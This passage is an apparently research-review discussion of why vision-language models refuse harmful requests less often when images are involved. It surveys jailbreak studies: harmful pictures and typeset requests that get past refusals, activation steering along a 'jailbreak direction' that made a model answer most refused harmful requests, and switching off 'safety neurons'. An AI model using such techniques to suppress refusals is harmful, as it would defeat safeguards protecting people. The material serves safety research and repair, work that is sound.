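Wei and colleagues used a keyword search to find warnings in harmful answers. Such warnings seem like direct evidence that the model recognised the harm, but some of the keywords are ordinary phrases, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which also appear in text that isn't a warning. In their own example, an answer about hacking says that "it is essential to" cover one's tracks, which is advice to the hacker. The same answer ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal, so the search finds real warnings as well as false ones.

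A model usually decides whether to refuse in its first few words, but a warning often comes at the end. By then, the model's input includes its own harmful answer, which may make the harm easier to detect. A late warning therefore doesn't show that the model had classified the request as harmful before it began to answer.

Images may also change what a request seems to mean. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on openly harmful text from 90.7 to 76.9 per cent. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first. The image may have made the request look like a task about the image, which would affect how the model classifies the request as well as whether it refuses.

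### A direction defined by the outcome

Wei and colleagues next tried to isolate the part of the image-induced shift that leads to jailbreaks. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of jailbroken inputs, μ(jail), and of refused inputs, μ(ref). The jailbreak direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ(jail) − μ(ref)) / |μ(jail) − μ(ref)|

They then measured how far an image moves a given request along this direction:

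s(x) = Δh(x) · d

Here Δh(x) is the image-induced shift. A large s means that the image moves the request towards the states that usually precede harmful answers.

In the middle and deep layers, s was larger for jailbroken inputs than for refused ones. Both s and the attack success rate rose when the researchers removed noise from harmful pictures or chose pictures that matched the request more closely. They conclude that s explains why such pictures are more effective.

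Much of the gap between jailbroken and refused inputs follows from how d is defined. Suppose that, with images, jailbroken inputs have an average position of 6 along d and refused inputs have an average of 2. If both groups average 1 as text alone, adding the images shifts them by 5 and 1 on average. The gap of 4 between those shifts is the distance between the two averages that define d. A gap would therefore appear whatever caused the model to answer, including a failure to notice the harm.

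The definition doesn't guarantee the result for harmless inputs. Their values of s were near zero relative to the size of the whole shift, so images don't push every request along d. This makes sense if a harmless request triggers no refusal for the image to undo.

The best evidence that d matters comes from changing the hidden states. The table gives the percentage of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B that succeeded, for requests with generated pictures and typeset words.

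| Change to the hidden states | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Remove half of the shift along d | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Remove all of it | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Remove the same amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

The researchers also tested the reverse by adding the average shift of successful jailbreaks along d to harmful requests that the model had refused. The model then answered 79.9 per cent of them, compared with 1.6 per cent after a random change of the same size.

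These results show that moving the hidden state along d affects whether the model refuses, but not why an image moves the state that way. The same kind of direction exists in models that never receive images. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed one from the difference between harmful requests that got past a language model's refusals and those that didn't. Adding it made the model answer 20 to 70 per cent of the requests it had refused, and subtracting it restored nearly all refusals. That study treats refusal as a step after recognising harm. The hidden state would move along a direction at this step in much the same way whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse.

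Removing the shift may also do more than undo the image's effect. At a single layer, the corrected hidden state is h − s · d, which has the same position along d as the text alone. When only the image conveys the harm, that text is something like "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", which gives the model little reason to refuse. Yet the correction lowered InternVL-Chat-19B's attack success rate on such requests from 67.7 to 3.6 per cent. The method corrects every layer, and the effects of earlier corrections carry forward, so the total change may go well past the text-only position, which could explain the drop.

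The behaviour that Wei and colleagues explain is also much rarer in newer models. With the same kind of pictures, the attack success rate on HADES was 14.9 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Does the refusal mechanism still work with images?

*MMAligner* examines whether the mechanism that makes a VLM refuse harmful text is missing or merely inactive when the input includes an image. It compares hidden states for safe texts with those for harmful texts that the model refused, and finds the main direction along which they differ, which it calls the safety subspace. It then shifts the hidden states of safe inputs along this direction until the model begins to refuse, and uses the median distance as the refusal boundary.

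The table gives results for 972 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, first as text and then with the harm in a picture. The last column shows how often the model refused safe inputs with images after a push equal to the boundary distance. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused: text → image | Inside boundary: text → image | Safe inputs refused after push |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 → 0.6 | 31.9 → 0 | 78 |
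| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4 → 4.0 | 31.8 → about 0 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 → 49.8 | 91.6 → 42.6 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2 → 49.3 | 89.0 → 51.9 | 82 |

Pushing the same distance in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8 per cent of cases, and pushing at right angles did so in at most 18 per cent. *MMAligner* concludes that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works with images, but images keep harmful requests from reaching the boundary.

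The high refusal rates in the last column are partly a result of the method. The developers chose a distance that made the model switch to refusing the median safe input, so it should refuse about half of similar inputs moved the same distance. The comparison with other directions is more informative because it shows that a direction learned from text still controls refusals when an image is present.

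This supports the claim that the models can still refuse, but not the claim that they recognise the harm. The direction comes from comparing harmful texts that were refused with safe texts that were answered, so it combines harmfulness and refusal. Harmful requests with images ended up closer to safe ones along this direction, which is also what Zou and colleagues' view predicts.

The requests with images were also worded differently from the text versions, which is the problem Wei and colleagues identified. *MMAligner* reports two checks, in which GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judged that at least 97 per cent of the harmful pairs had the same intent. But this agreement is hard to interpret because, according to the published instructions, the judges would receive only the text part of the version with an image, and that text often doesn't state the harmful aim.

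In the other check, GPT-5.4-mini judged that 83 to 98 per cent of answers to harmful requests with images dealt at least partly with the harmful task. So the models had usually understood the request in the picture, but they could have done so without classifying it as harmful. The check seems to cover only a sample of answers, because LLaVA-NeXT's results are exactly 25, 68.75 and 6.25 per cent, which can't come from all 933 requests it didn't refuse.

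The size of the drop in refusals is uncertain too. LLaVA refused 0.6 per cent of 972 requests with images in one test, but 25.4 per cent in another test that used 772 of the same requests. Either LLaVA answered differently in the two tests or its refusals were scored differently.

### Dangers that models can identify but judge safe

Some requests are dangerous only when paired with a picture. "Can I cross now?" is harmless as text, but crossing is unsafe if the picture shows a red light. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used such cases to test separately whether a model can perceive a danger and whether it judges the situation unsafe.

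They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in a small region. In one pair, the item on a child's saucer is a detergent pod only in the unsafe image. They told three VLMs to act as safety classifiers and answer yes if the image and the request were safe together, and no otherwise. In a separate run, they asked the VLMs directly about the edited detail, such as whether the item was a detergent pod.

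| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail identified in both images (of 60 pairs) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety judged correctly for both images (of 60 pairs) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard correctly identified | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases in which a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had answered the question about the hazard correctly. In 54 of those 61 cases, it also answered correctly for the safe image, where the right answer was different, so a habit of saying yes can't explain most of the correct answers. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Gemma-4-26B identified the hazard in 25 of the 32 unsafe images it judged safe, and Muse-Glimmer-30B did so in 22 of 24.

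A correct answer shows that the information is available when the question points to it, but not that the model uses it when judging safety. So the researchers traced how information about the hazard moves through the network.

### Where the information gets lost

The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran a model on the unsafe image, replaced some of its hidden states with those from the safe image, and measured how much of the "safe" verdict returned:

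R = (P(patched) − P(unsafe)) / (P(safe) − P(unsafe))

P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "safe". If P is 0.1 for the unsafe image, 0.9 for the safe one and 0.7 after patching, then R = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the replaced states account for three quarters of the difference in P between the two images.

When the models judged both images correctly, the information took the same route in all three:

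1. In early layers, it was mainly in the image tokens. Patching the edited region gave an average R of 0.34 to 0.57, while patching as many random image tokens gave at most 0.02.
2. In middle layers, it moved to the text after the image, including the request and the markers that precede the answer.
3. In later layers, it reached the last input position, which determines the answer.

Blocking the last position from using the image tokens directly left at least 92 per cent of the gap between the two verdicts. Blocking the text after the image from using the image tokens left only 24 to 56 per cent. The text between the image and the last position is therefore an important part of the route by which the image affects the verdict.

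The researchers then examined 59 missed hazards that the models could identify, all from pairs in which the models judged both images safe. They measured how far the hazard moved the hidden states, as a percentage of the average movement in correctly judged pairs.

| Position and question | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region, safety question | 79 | 63 | 70 |
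| Text after the image, safety question | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Text after the image, question about the detail | 85 | 77 | 75 |

The image tokens encoded the hazard, but little of this information reached the text tokens when the model had to judge safety. Much more reached them when the model was asked about the detail itself. At the last position, the hazard moved the hidden state towards "unsafe" only 13 to 24 per cent as far as it did in pairs the model judged correctly.

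Increasing the text's attention to the edited region made the models detect 19 of the 59 hazards, compared with 10 when the increase was applied to random image tokens. Choosing the image tokens without using the edit's location raised the number to 32. Changing the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict recovered at most 18, so a lenient threshold explains only part of the problem.

These failures don't fit either view neatly. The models perceived the hazard, but their final hidden state showed little sign that the situation was unsafe. The failure comes between perceiving the detail and classifying the situation.

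Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested everyday questions without malicious intent, not jailbreaks, and their main results are yes-or-no verdicts rather than refusals. They also tested ordinary answers, and moving the hidden states towards "unsafe" raised the share with a warning from 42–53 to 60–82 per cent. This links the verdicts to how the models normally respond, but it doesn't show that harmful text loses its effect in the same way. When the text states the harm, the model doesn't need to carry that information over from the image.

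### What each view implies for forgetting

If images make harmful requests look safe, a VLM could give harmful answers even if fine-tuning had left its refusals intact. Zou and colleagues therefore dispute the forgetting explanation. They cite Guo and colleagues, among others, for the claim that fine-tuning does little damage to the backbone, but they tested only finished VLMs and didn't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

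Forgetting is a poor description of failures on dangers that only a picture conveys, because a text-only backbone never learned to judge pictures. Training may still be at fault, because it taught the VLM to use image details when answering questions about a picture, but not to use them equally well when judging safety.

The failed-refusal view is easier to combine with forgetting. Fine-tuning could leave a model's representation of harm intact but weaken the link between that representation and refusal. The model would then recognise harmful requests but still answer them. The higher refusal threshold in Zong and colleagues' text-only results fits this. An image could weaken the same link further.

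The interventions by Wei and colleagues and in *MMAligner*, like the CMRM results, are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases the ability to refuse. But the interventions would also work if fine-tuning had only made refusals harder to trigger.

Comparing LLaVA before and after fine-tuning could separate these possibilities if harmfulness and refusal were tracked as two directions in the model's activations. If fine-tuning weakened only the refusal signal on text, that would suggest the model had forgotten the link between harm and refusal. If adding an image weakened the harmfulness signal even with the original weights, a failure to detect harm would explain at least part of the problem without any forgetting.

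## Did safety training on text ever cover harm shown in images?

Safety training on text seems to have only partly covered harm shown in images. In newer VLMs, refusals carry over well to harmful words inside a picture, but less well to harm that only the scene conveys. This points to a third explanation for why VLMs are easier to jailbreak, besides fine-tuning making them forget refusals and image inputs suppressing those refusals. Their training may never have taught them to refuse harm that only a picture shows.

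This explanation applies only to harm shown in images. It doesn't explain the extra harmful answers that Zong and colleagues found with text-only prompts, or LLaVA's answers to openly harmful questions paired with a blank image.

### Refusals that don't carry over

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) makes an early version of the argument that vision-language fine-tuning preserves the safety mechanism for text without transferring it to images. It compares VLMs with their backbone language models on 20,531 toxic images paired with captions of the same meaning. The VLMs resisted the toxic captions about as well as their backbones did, but they hardly resisted the images.

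The first half of that conclusion depends on the test used, since Zong and colleagues did find losses on text. The second half may have another explanation, because a caption states the harm outright, while a model has to infer it from a picture.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is a useful case because its original language model weights never changed. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* measures how similar the model's hidden states are for two harmless requests, and how similar they are for a harmless and a harmful one. The two measurements diverge in layers 9 to 20 when the harm is in the text, but not when it is in the image. The paper concludes that these layers stay inactive for harmful images. But images differ from one another in many ways, so harm may add little to the overall difference even if these layers contain some information about it.

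Refusals can also fail to carry over to a new kind of output. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs 15,401 harmful questions about pictures in two forms. One form called for an answer in words, and the other for a point or a box marking the person or object. The image and the harmful aim stayed the same. On three tests, the models refused an average of 63, 76 and 44 per cent of the questions when asked to answer in words, but only 19, 17 and 13 per cent when asked to mark something.

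They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals in one form at a time. The table shows the percentage of directly harmful requests the model refused.

| Training | Answer in words | Point or box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 9.7 |
| Refusals of questions in words | 86.5 | 1.8 |
| Refusals of requests to mark something | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Training the model to refuse in words did not teach it to refuse marking requests, as the third explanation would predict for a format that safety training had left out. The drop from 9.7 to 1.8 per cent may have another cause, because the training data also contained ordinary marking tasks with helpful answers. Training the model to refuse marking requests did carry over to words, but part of that gain was over-refusal. In a separate test, this model refused 55 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 15.3 per cent before training.

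### Ten models and 24 kinds of input

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, researchers at SB Intuitions, a company in Tokyo, tested the carry-over from text to images in more detail. They gave ten VLMs 472 harmful requests and combined three kinds of text with eight image conditions. The text was one of the following:

- the harmful request itself
- an unrelated harmless request
- a neutral request, identical every time, to list the steps of the activity in the image

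The image conditions were no image, a blank square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful activity, and the harmful request typeset in three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table shows the ten models' average refusal rates in per cent and includes only the plainest of the three typeset styles.

| Text | No image | Blank | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Typeset request |
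|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92.6 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| Harmless | 2.6 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 29.2 |
| Neutral | – | – | – | 65.3 | 87.5 |

The neutral requests are the best test of whether refusals cover images, because only the picture conveys the harm. The models refused 87.5 per cent of these requests when the picture contained harmful words, close to the 92.6 per cent they refused when the same requests were given as text. When the picture showed a scene, they refused 65.3 per cent. Both kinds of picture reach the language model as image tokens, so the image format can't be the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that a model reads the words in the picture and then treats them much like text.

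The ten models' refusal rates for harmful scenes ranged from 10.4 per cent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, and four models refused about nine in ten. Those four had learned to refuse harm in pictures, although they may have learned it from safety training that included images. Some failures to refuse may have occurred because the picture did not make the harmful aim clear.

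A model should usually answer a harmless question even if the accompanying picture is unpleasant. The low refusal rate for harmless requests with harmful pictures is therefore weak evidence that the safety mechanism ignores the image, though the researchers treat it as a sign of this. The refusal rate was also nearly as high with ordinary photographs, so most of the refusals probably have little to do with harm in the picture.

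### Searching for safety neurons

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. By a neuron they mean a single number that the model computes in one component of one layer. Their search has three steps:

1. **Probe.** They collect harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, then look for neurons whose values differ most between the two groups. This reduces about a million candidates to roughly 2,000, of which they test the top 500.
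2. **Patch.** They set one neuron at a time to its average value for harmless requests and measure how much the probability of starting with a refusal drops.
3. **Repeat.** They switch off the neurons they have confirmed and search again, because other neurons can take over the same job. They do this for up to three rounds.

For each neuron, the patching step computes

ΔP = P(refusal, original) − P(refusal, patched)

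and averages ΔP over 250 harmful requests. Changing any neuron may move the output a little, so the researchers compare the result with 300 control neurons:

Z = (average ΔP − average for controls) / standard deviation for controls

They confirm a neuron if its Z is too large to attribute to chance, after correcting for the number of neurons tested. The repetition matters because a single round misses some neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76 text safety neurons in the first round, 22 more in the second and 7 more in the third.

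To find visual safety neurons, they ran the same search on 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images, each paired with the neutral request. They also searched one more component of each layer, which gave the visual search a better chance of finding such neurons.

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01 per cent of all neurons, but only 0 to 9 visual ones. The table shows six of the models. Its last three columns give the refusal rate for neutral requests with harmful pictures, and the change in percentage points when the researchers switched off each set of neurons.

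| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Refused | Text neurons off | Visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1% | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4% | +0.2 | – |

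Across all ten models, switching off neurons identified using text alone lowered refusals of harmful pictures by about 20 points. Those neurons therefore help the models refuse harm that only a picture conveys. This counts against the strictest form of the third explanation, in which text training gives no protection against harmful images.

Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals of requests that stated the harm in words by 43 points on average, with drops ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

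The visual neurons seem to respond to features of particular image collections. Switching off the single visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals by 40 points on new images from the collections used in the search, but did not change refusals on a separate set. One collection supplied 82.5 per cent of the harmful images, so a search using more varied images might have found different neurons.

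The comparison between text and visual neurons is also uneven, because the researchers switched off dozens of text neurons but only a handful of visual ones. Some text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Qwen3.5-9B received the 472 harmful requests as text, switching off these neurons reduced stock phrases such as "I cannot", but the drop in refusals counted by the judge was only 9 per cent as large.

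### Five directions against fifty

A refusal mechanism could depend on many neurons and still be simple if they all act along a few directions in hidden-state space. To test this, the researchers found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs and removed the part of the hidden state along them. If a few directions control refusal, removing those should have nearly the full effect, and removing more should add little. The researchers conclude that text safety occupies about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they report the change in refusal rate in percentage points, using keyword matching to identify refusals.

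| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Images | Random, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These figures only weakly support that contrast. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, while switching off the model's text neurons lowered refusals of harmful text by 72 points, so the method for finding directions probably missed most of what makes this model refuse harmful text. The text effect may level off at five directions because the method found few that matter.

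For images, removing more directions has a larger effect, but so does removing more random directions. After subtracting the random effect, removing one direction accounts for 25 points, five for 22 and fifty for 28, so on this measure removing one has nearly as much effect as removing fifty.

The researchers also measured the visual effect in three sizes of Qwen3-VL, but reported no random controls for them. Going from 5 to 50 directions added 35 points in the 2B model, 15 in the 8B and 9 in the 32B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random directions added 14 points over the same range, so only the 2B result clearly exceeds what general disturbance might produce. The neuron counts are stronger evidence than the direction counts that text and images differ.

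### Models trained on images from early on

The researchers found far fewer visual than text safety neurons even in models that didn't have vision added late. They class four of their ten models as natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B, its Thinking edition, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. These had 51 to 130 text safety neurons and 0 to 9 visual ones, much like the six adapted models. The researchers conclude that the imbalance doesn't come merely from how developers add vision.

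The refusal rates are consistent with that conclusion. When only the image conveyed the harm, the four natively multimodal models refused 61 per cent of requests on average and the six adapted models refused 68 per cent. Rates varied much more within each group than between the two averages. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4 per cent and its Thinking edition 50.8 per cent, so early training on images does not by itself determine how well a model refuses harmful scenes.

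A likely reason for the similarity is that safety training for both kinds of model consists largely of text. That would fit the third explanation, since a model can be trained on images from the start but on few examples of refusing harmful ones. The researchers did not examine the models' safety data, so this is a guess.

The evidence from the four models is also weaker than it looks from the counts. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7 per cent of the harmful images used in the search, so there were few refusals for visual neurons to explain. In both editions of Qwen3.5, the text neurons mainly affected the wording of refusals. Gemma-4 is the most informative case, because it refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful images, as measured by keyword matching, yet the search found no visual neurons. None of the four has results for visual directions, so the claim about fifty directions is based only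 on adapted models.

The comparison also can't show whether adapted models forgot refusals on text, because natively multimodal models have no original backbone to compare with.

### Does refusal depend on the text or the image?

The SB Intuitions researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect. They found that a blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 settings. Much of the disagreement comes from the requests each group chose.

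The SB Intuitions researchers scored 1,873 harmful requests for quality, which left 992, and then kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as text. This selection leaves little room for refusals to rise and removes many of the requests closest to the threshold for refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to requests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also used harmless requests that sound risky, many of which lie close to the threshold.

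The same shift in a threshold can look negligible on one set and large on the other. Suppose an image makes a model stricter by 0.52 on the scale of the normal curve:

- With 97 per cent refused, z rises from 1.88 to 2.40, and refusals rise to 99.2 per cent.
- With 50 per cent refused, z rises from 0 to 0.52, and refusals rise to 69.8 per cent.

The two studies share five models, and their results on harmful requests are similar. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, first without an image and then with a blank one. Zhang and colleagues ran the last two models with reasoning mode off.

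| Model | Harmful, SB Intuitions | Harmful, Zhang | Risky-sounding but harmless, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 31.5 → 27.8 |

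For Qwen3-VL-8B, both studies found a rise of about 1.5 points on harmful requests. The blank image made the model much stricter, but this shows only in the results for harmless requests.

The exceptions in the SB Intuitions results support the same conclusion. Of the shared models, Qwen3-VL-2B had the most room to become stricter, and its refusals of harmful text rose by 10 points with a blank image and by 13.7 with an ordinary photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate stayed at about 91 per cent with an ordinary photograph but fell to 76.9 per cent with a harmful picture, so the picture's content mattered. The researchers name only these two exceptions, though GLM-4.1V's rate also fell, from 79.2 to 67.8 per cent, with a harmful picture.

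Both groups can therefore be partly right. For openly harmful requests, the text affects refusals far more than the image does. Without an image, changing the request from harmful to harmless lowered the average refusal rate by 90 points, while changing the image alongside harmful text moved the average by only a few points. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also reports that a neutral text prompt lowered refusals on MM-SafetyBench in every model tested.

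An image can affect whether a model refuses a borderline request almost as much as the wording does. In LLaVA Clean, adding a blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests by 32.5 points, compared with a 41-point gap in refusals between harmful and harmless requests without an image.

The SB Intuitions researchers' results for neutral requests also contradict the "not the image" part of their conclusion. When the same neutral text accompanied harmful scenes, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4 per cent of requests and GLM-4.1V refused 10.4 per cent. Unless the neutral wording itself provokes refusals, the models that refused must have been responding to the picture. Refusal rates for the same wording with ordinary photographs would show whether it does, but the paper's tables don't include them.

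### Closed models of 2026

For closed models, evidence that harmful requests succeed more often as images than as text is mixed. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that visual requests got past closed models' safeguards more often than equivalent text requests in only 6 of 15 comparisons.

Other tests show that closed models can still miss harm in inputs with images. In *MMAligner*, two closed models refused 57 and 47 per cent of harmful requests that combined text with a picture. Shayegani and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6 per cent of directly harmful questions about pictures when it had to answer in words, and 74.1 per cent when it had to mark something. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 7.7 per cent of the marking requests. Both versions of each question included the same picture, so the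 differences between them reflect the form of the answer rather than the presence of an image.

Developers report image and text safety tests separately, but the results can't be compared directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of safe responses to disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had a drop on hateful content that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's main safety tests use a different set of conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from the difficulty of the requests rather than the images.

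Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports text and image safety separately, but only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro (+0.10 per cent for text and −0.33 per cent for images). Such small changes suggest that the two versions behave similarly, but they don't show whether either is less safe with images than with text. That would require scores for the same harmful requests in both forms.

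## What do successful repairs reveal about the cause?

VLMs can start refusing harmful requests again after little training, and sometimes without any when a written description replaces the image. But a repair can work without reversing the cause of the problem. For example, Guo and colleagues put a separate language model in front of the VLM to screen requests by their text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B as the filter, only 0.7 per cent of VLSafe's harmful questions got through. The filter changes neither the VLM's weights nor how it handles images, so its success is compatible with any explanation.

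A repair is more informative when the explanations disagree about whether it should work. For harmful requests that include an image, they predict roughly the following:

| Main cause | Refusal training on text alone | Refusal training with images | Replacing the image with a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning erased refusals | Helps | Helps | Helps little |
| Images suppress refusals | Helps little | Helps | Helps |
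| Training never covered harm in pictures | Helps little if only the picture conveys the harm | Helps | Helps |

### Fine-tuning on VLGuard

All three explanations predict that refusal training with images works, so the success of VLGuard can't decide between them. Its effect on text-only requests is more revealing. Zong and colleagues either mixed VLGuard into LLaVA's training data or fine-tuned the finished model on it, together with 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary examples. The second method took less than an hour on two GPUs. These are the percentages of requests that each model answered, by keyword scoring:

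| Test | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 3.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 69.4 | 78.3 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 9.5 | 26.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| XSTest, safe | 74.0 | 91.2 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| FigStep | – | 90.4 | 0 | 0 |
| VLGuard, harmful request with safe image | – | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, harmful image | – | 72.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

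After repair with VLGuard, the LLaVA models did much better on the text tests than Vicuna, their language backbone. With the suffix, Vicuna answered 69 per cent of the harmful instructions, while the repaired models answered 11 to 13 per cent. On XSTest, the repaired models also separated unsafe from safe questions better, with a d′ of 2.4 or 2.7 compared with about 1.95 for Vicuna. Restoring only what LLaVA forgot should have returned the results to about Vicuna's level, so the models learned something new from VLGuard, whether or not it also revived old refusals.

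Another experiment by Zong and colleagues fits the idea that the ability to refuse survives and only needs to be reactivated. They trained LLaVA on 500 VLGuard images that included no privacy examples, and its ASR on harmful privacy images still fell to zero. However, a general tendency to refuse would also produce this result. When they trained LLaVA on VLGuard without ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6 per cent of XSTest's safe questions, down from 91.2.

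Cleaning the training data, by contrast, did not lower the attack success rate (ASR) for requests with images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) filtered LLaVA-1.5-7B's data with a version of Llama Guard that also processes images. The ASR on VLGuard's unsafe requests was 65.7 per cent with filtering and 64.3 per cent without it. Harmful training examples are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for LLaVA's failures with images, unless the filter missed most of them.

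### Text and image failures respond separately

Lee and colleagues applied several repairs to the VLM they had built from Llama-2-7B-Chat using filtered data. They also built a VLM from Tulu-2-7B, which has the same architecture but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the Tulu model, they used preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one.

| VLM and safety training | Text ASR | Image ASR | Safe XSTest questions refused |
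|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, none | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama-2, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu-2, none | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Tulu-2, text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Tulu-2, image-text preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Mixing in VLGuard nearly eliminated the failures on image tests but left most of the failures on text tests. If both kinds of failure came from losing a single ability to refuse, restoring that ability should have reduced both. A model can evidently learn to refuse when an image is present without becoming much safer on text. This matches the contrast between the two LLaVA versions that Zhang and colleagues tested with a blank image.

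Measured in z-scores, more than half of the improvement from text-only preference training carried over to images: the text rate fell by 0.61 and the image rate by 0.36. In percentages, the training looks like the reverse of mixing in VLGuard, because image ASR started so close to 100 per cent that even a sizeable change in the refusal threshold would hardly move it. When VLGuard was mixed in, the z-scores fell by 0.24 for text and 3.64 for images, so that repair still helped far more on images than on text.

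The image average also hides a much weaker result on SIUO, a benchmark that pairs harmless pictures with harmless text that are dangerous together. Mixing VLGuard into the training data cut the attack success rate to 0.4 per cent on MM-SafetyBench and to zero on FigStep, but only to 39.5 per cent on SIUO. Most of VLGuard's examples are more obviously harmful than SIUO's. The model learned to refuse inputs that resembled its training examples, as it would under any of the explanations.

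Zong and colleagues found much larger gains on text from the same kind of mixing. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, because Lee and colleagues' text average consists mainly of requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. On SORRY-Bench, where the requests are plainer, mixing in VLGuard lowered ASR from 26.2 to 15.8 per cent, still above the backbone's 6.5.

### Averaging the weights of two models

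Training an already trained model on VLGuard fixed both kinds of failure, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of XSTest's safe questions. Its average accuracy on image tasks also fell from 64.3 to 42.3 per cent. Most of that drop came from one test, MME, where it scored 2 per cent. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model was probably refusing or answering in a form that the scoring didn't accept, rather than failing to interpret the images.

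To reduce this side effect, Lee and colleagues merged the safe model with another version of the same VLM, which they had trained further on ordinary conversations about images:

W(merged) = 0.4 · W(safe) + 0.6 · W(chat)

The merged model's ASR was 0.3 per cent on text and 0.7 per cent with images, as low as the safe model's, and its accuracy on image tasks rose to 61.6 per cent. Both ingredients started from the same VLM, with weights W₀, so the formula can also be written as

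W(merged) = W₀ + 0.4 · [W(safe) − W₀] + 0.6 · [W(chat) − W₀]

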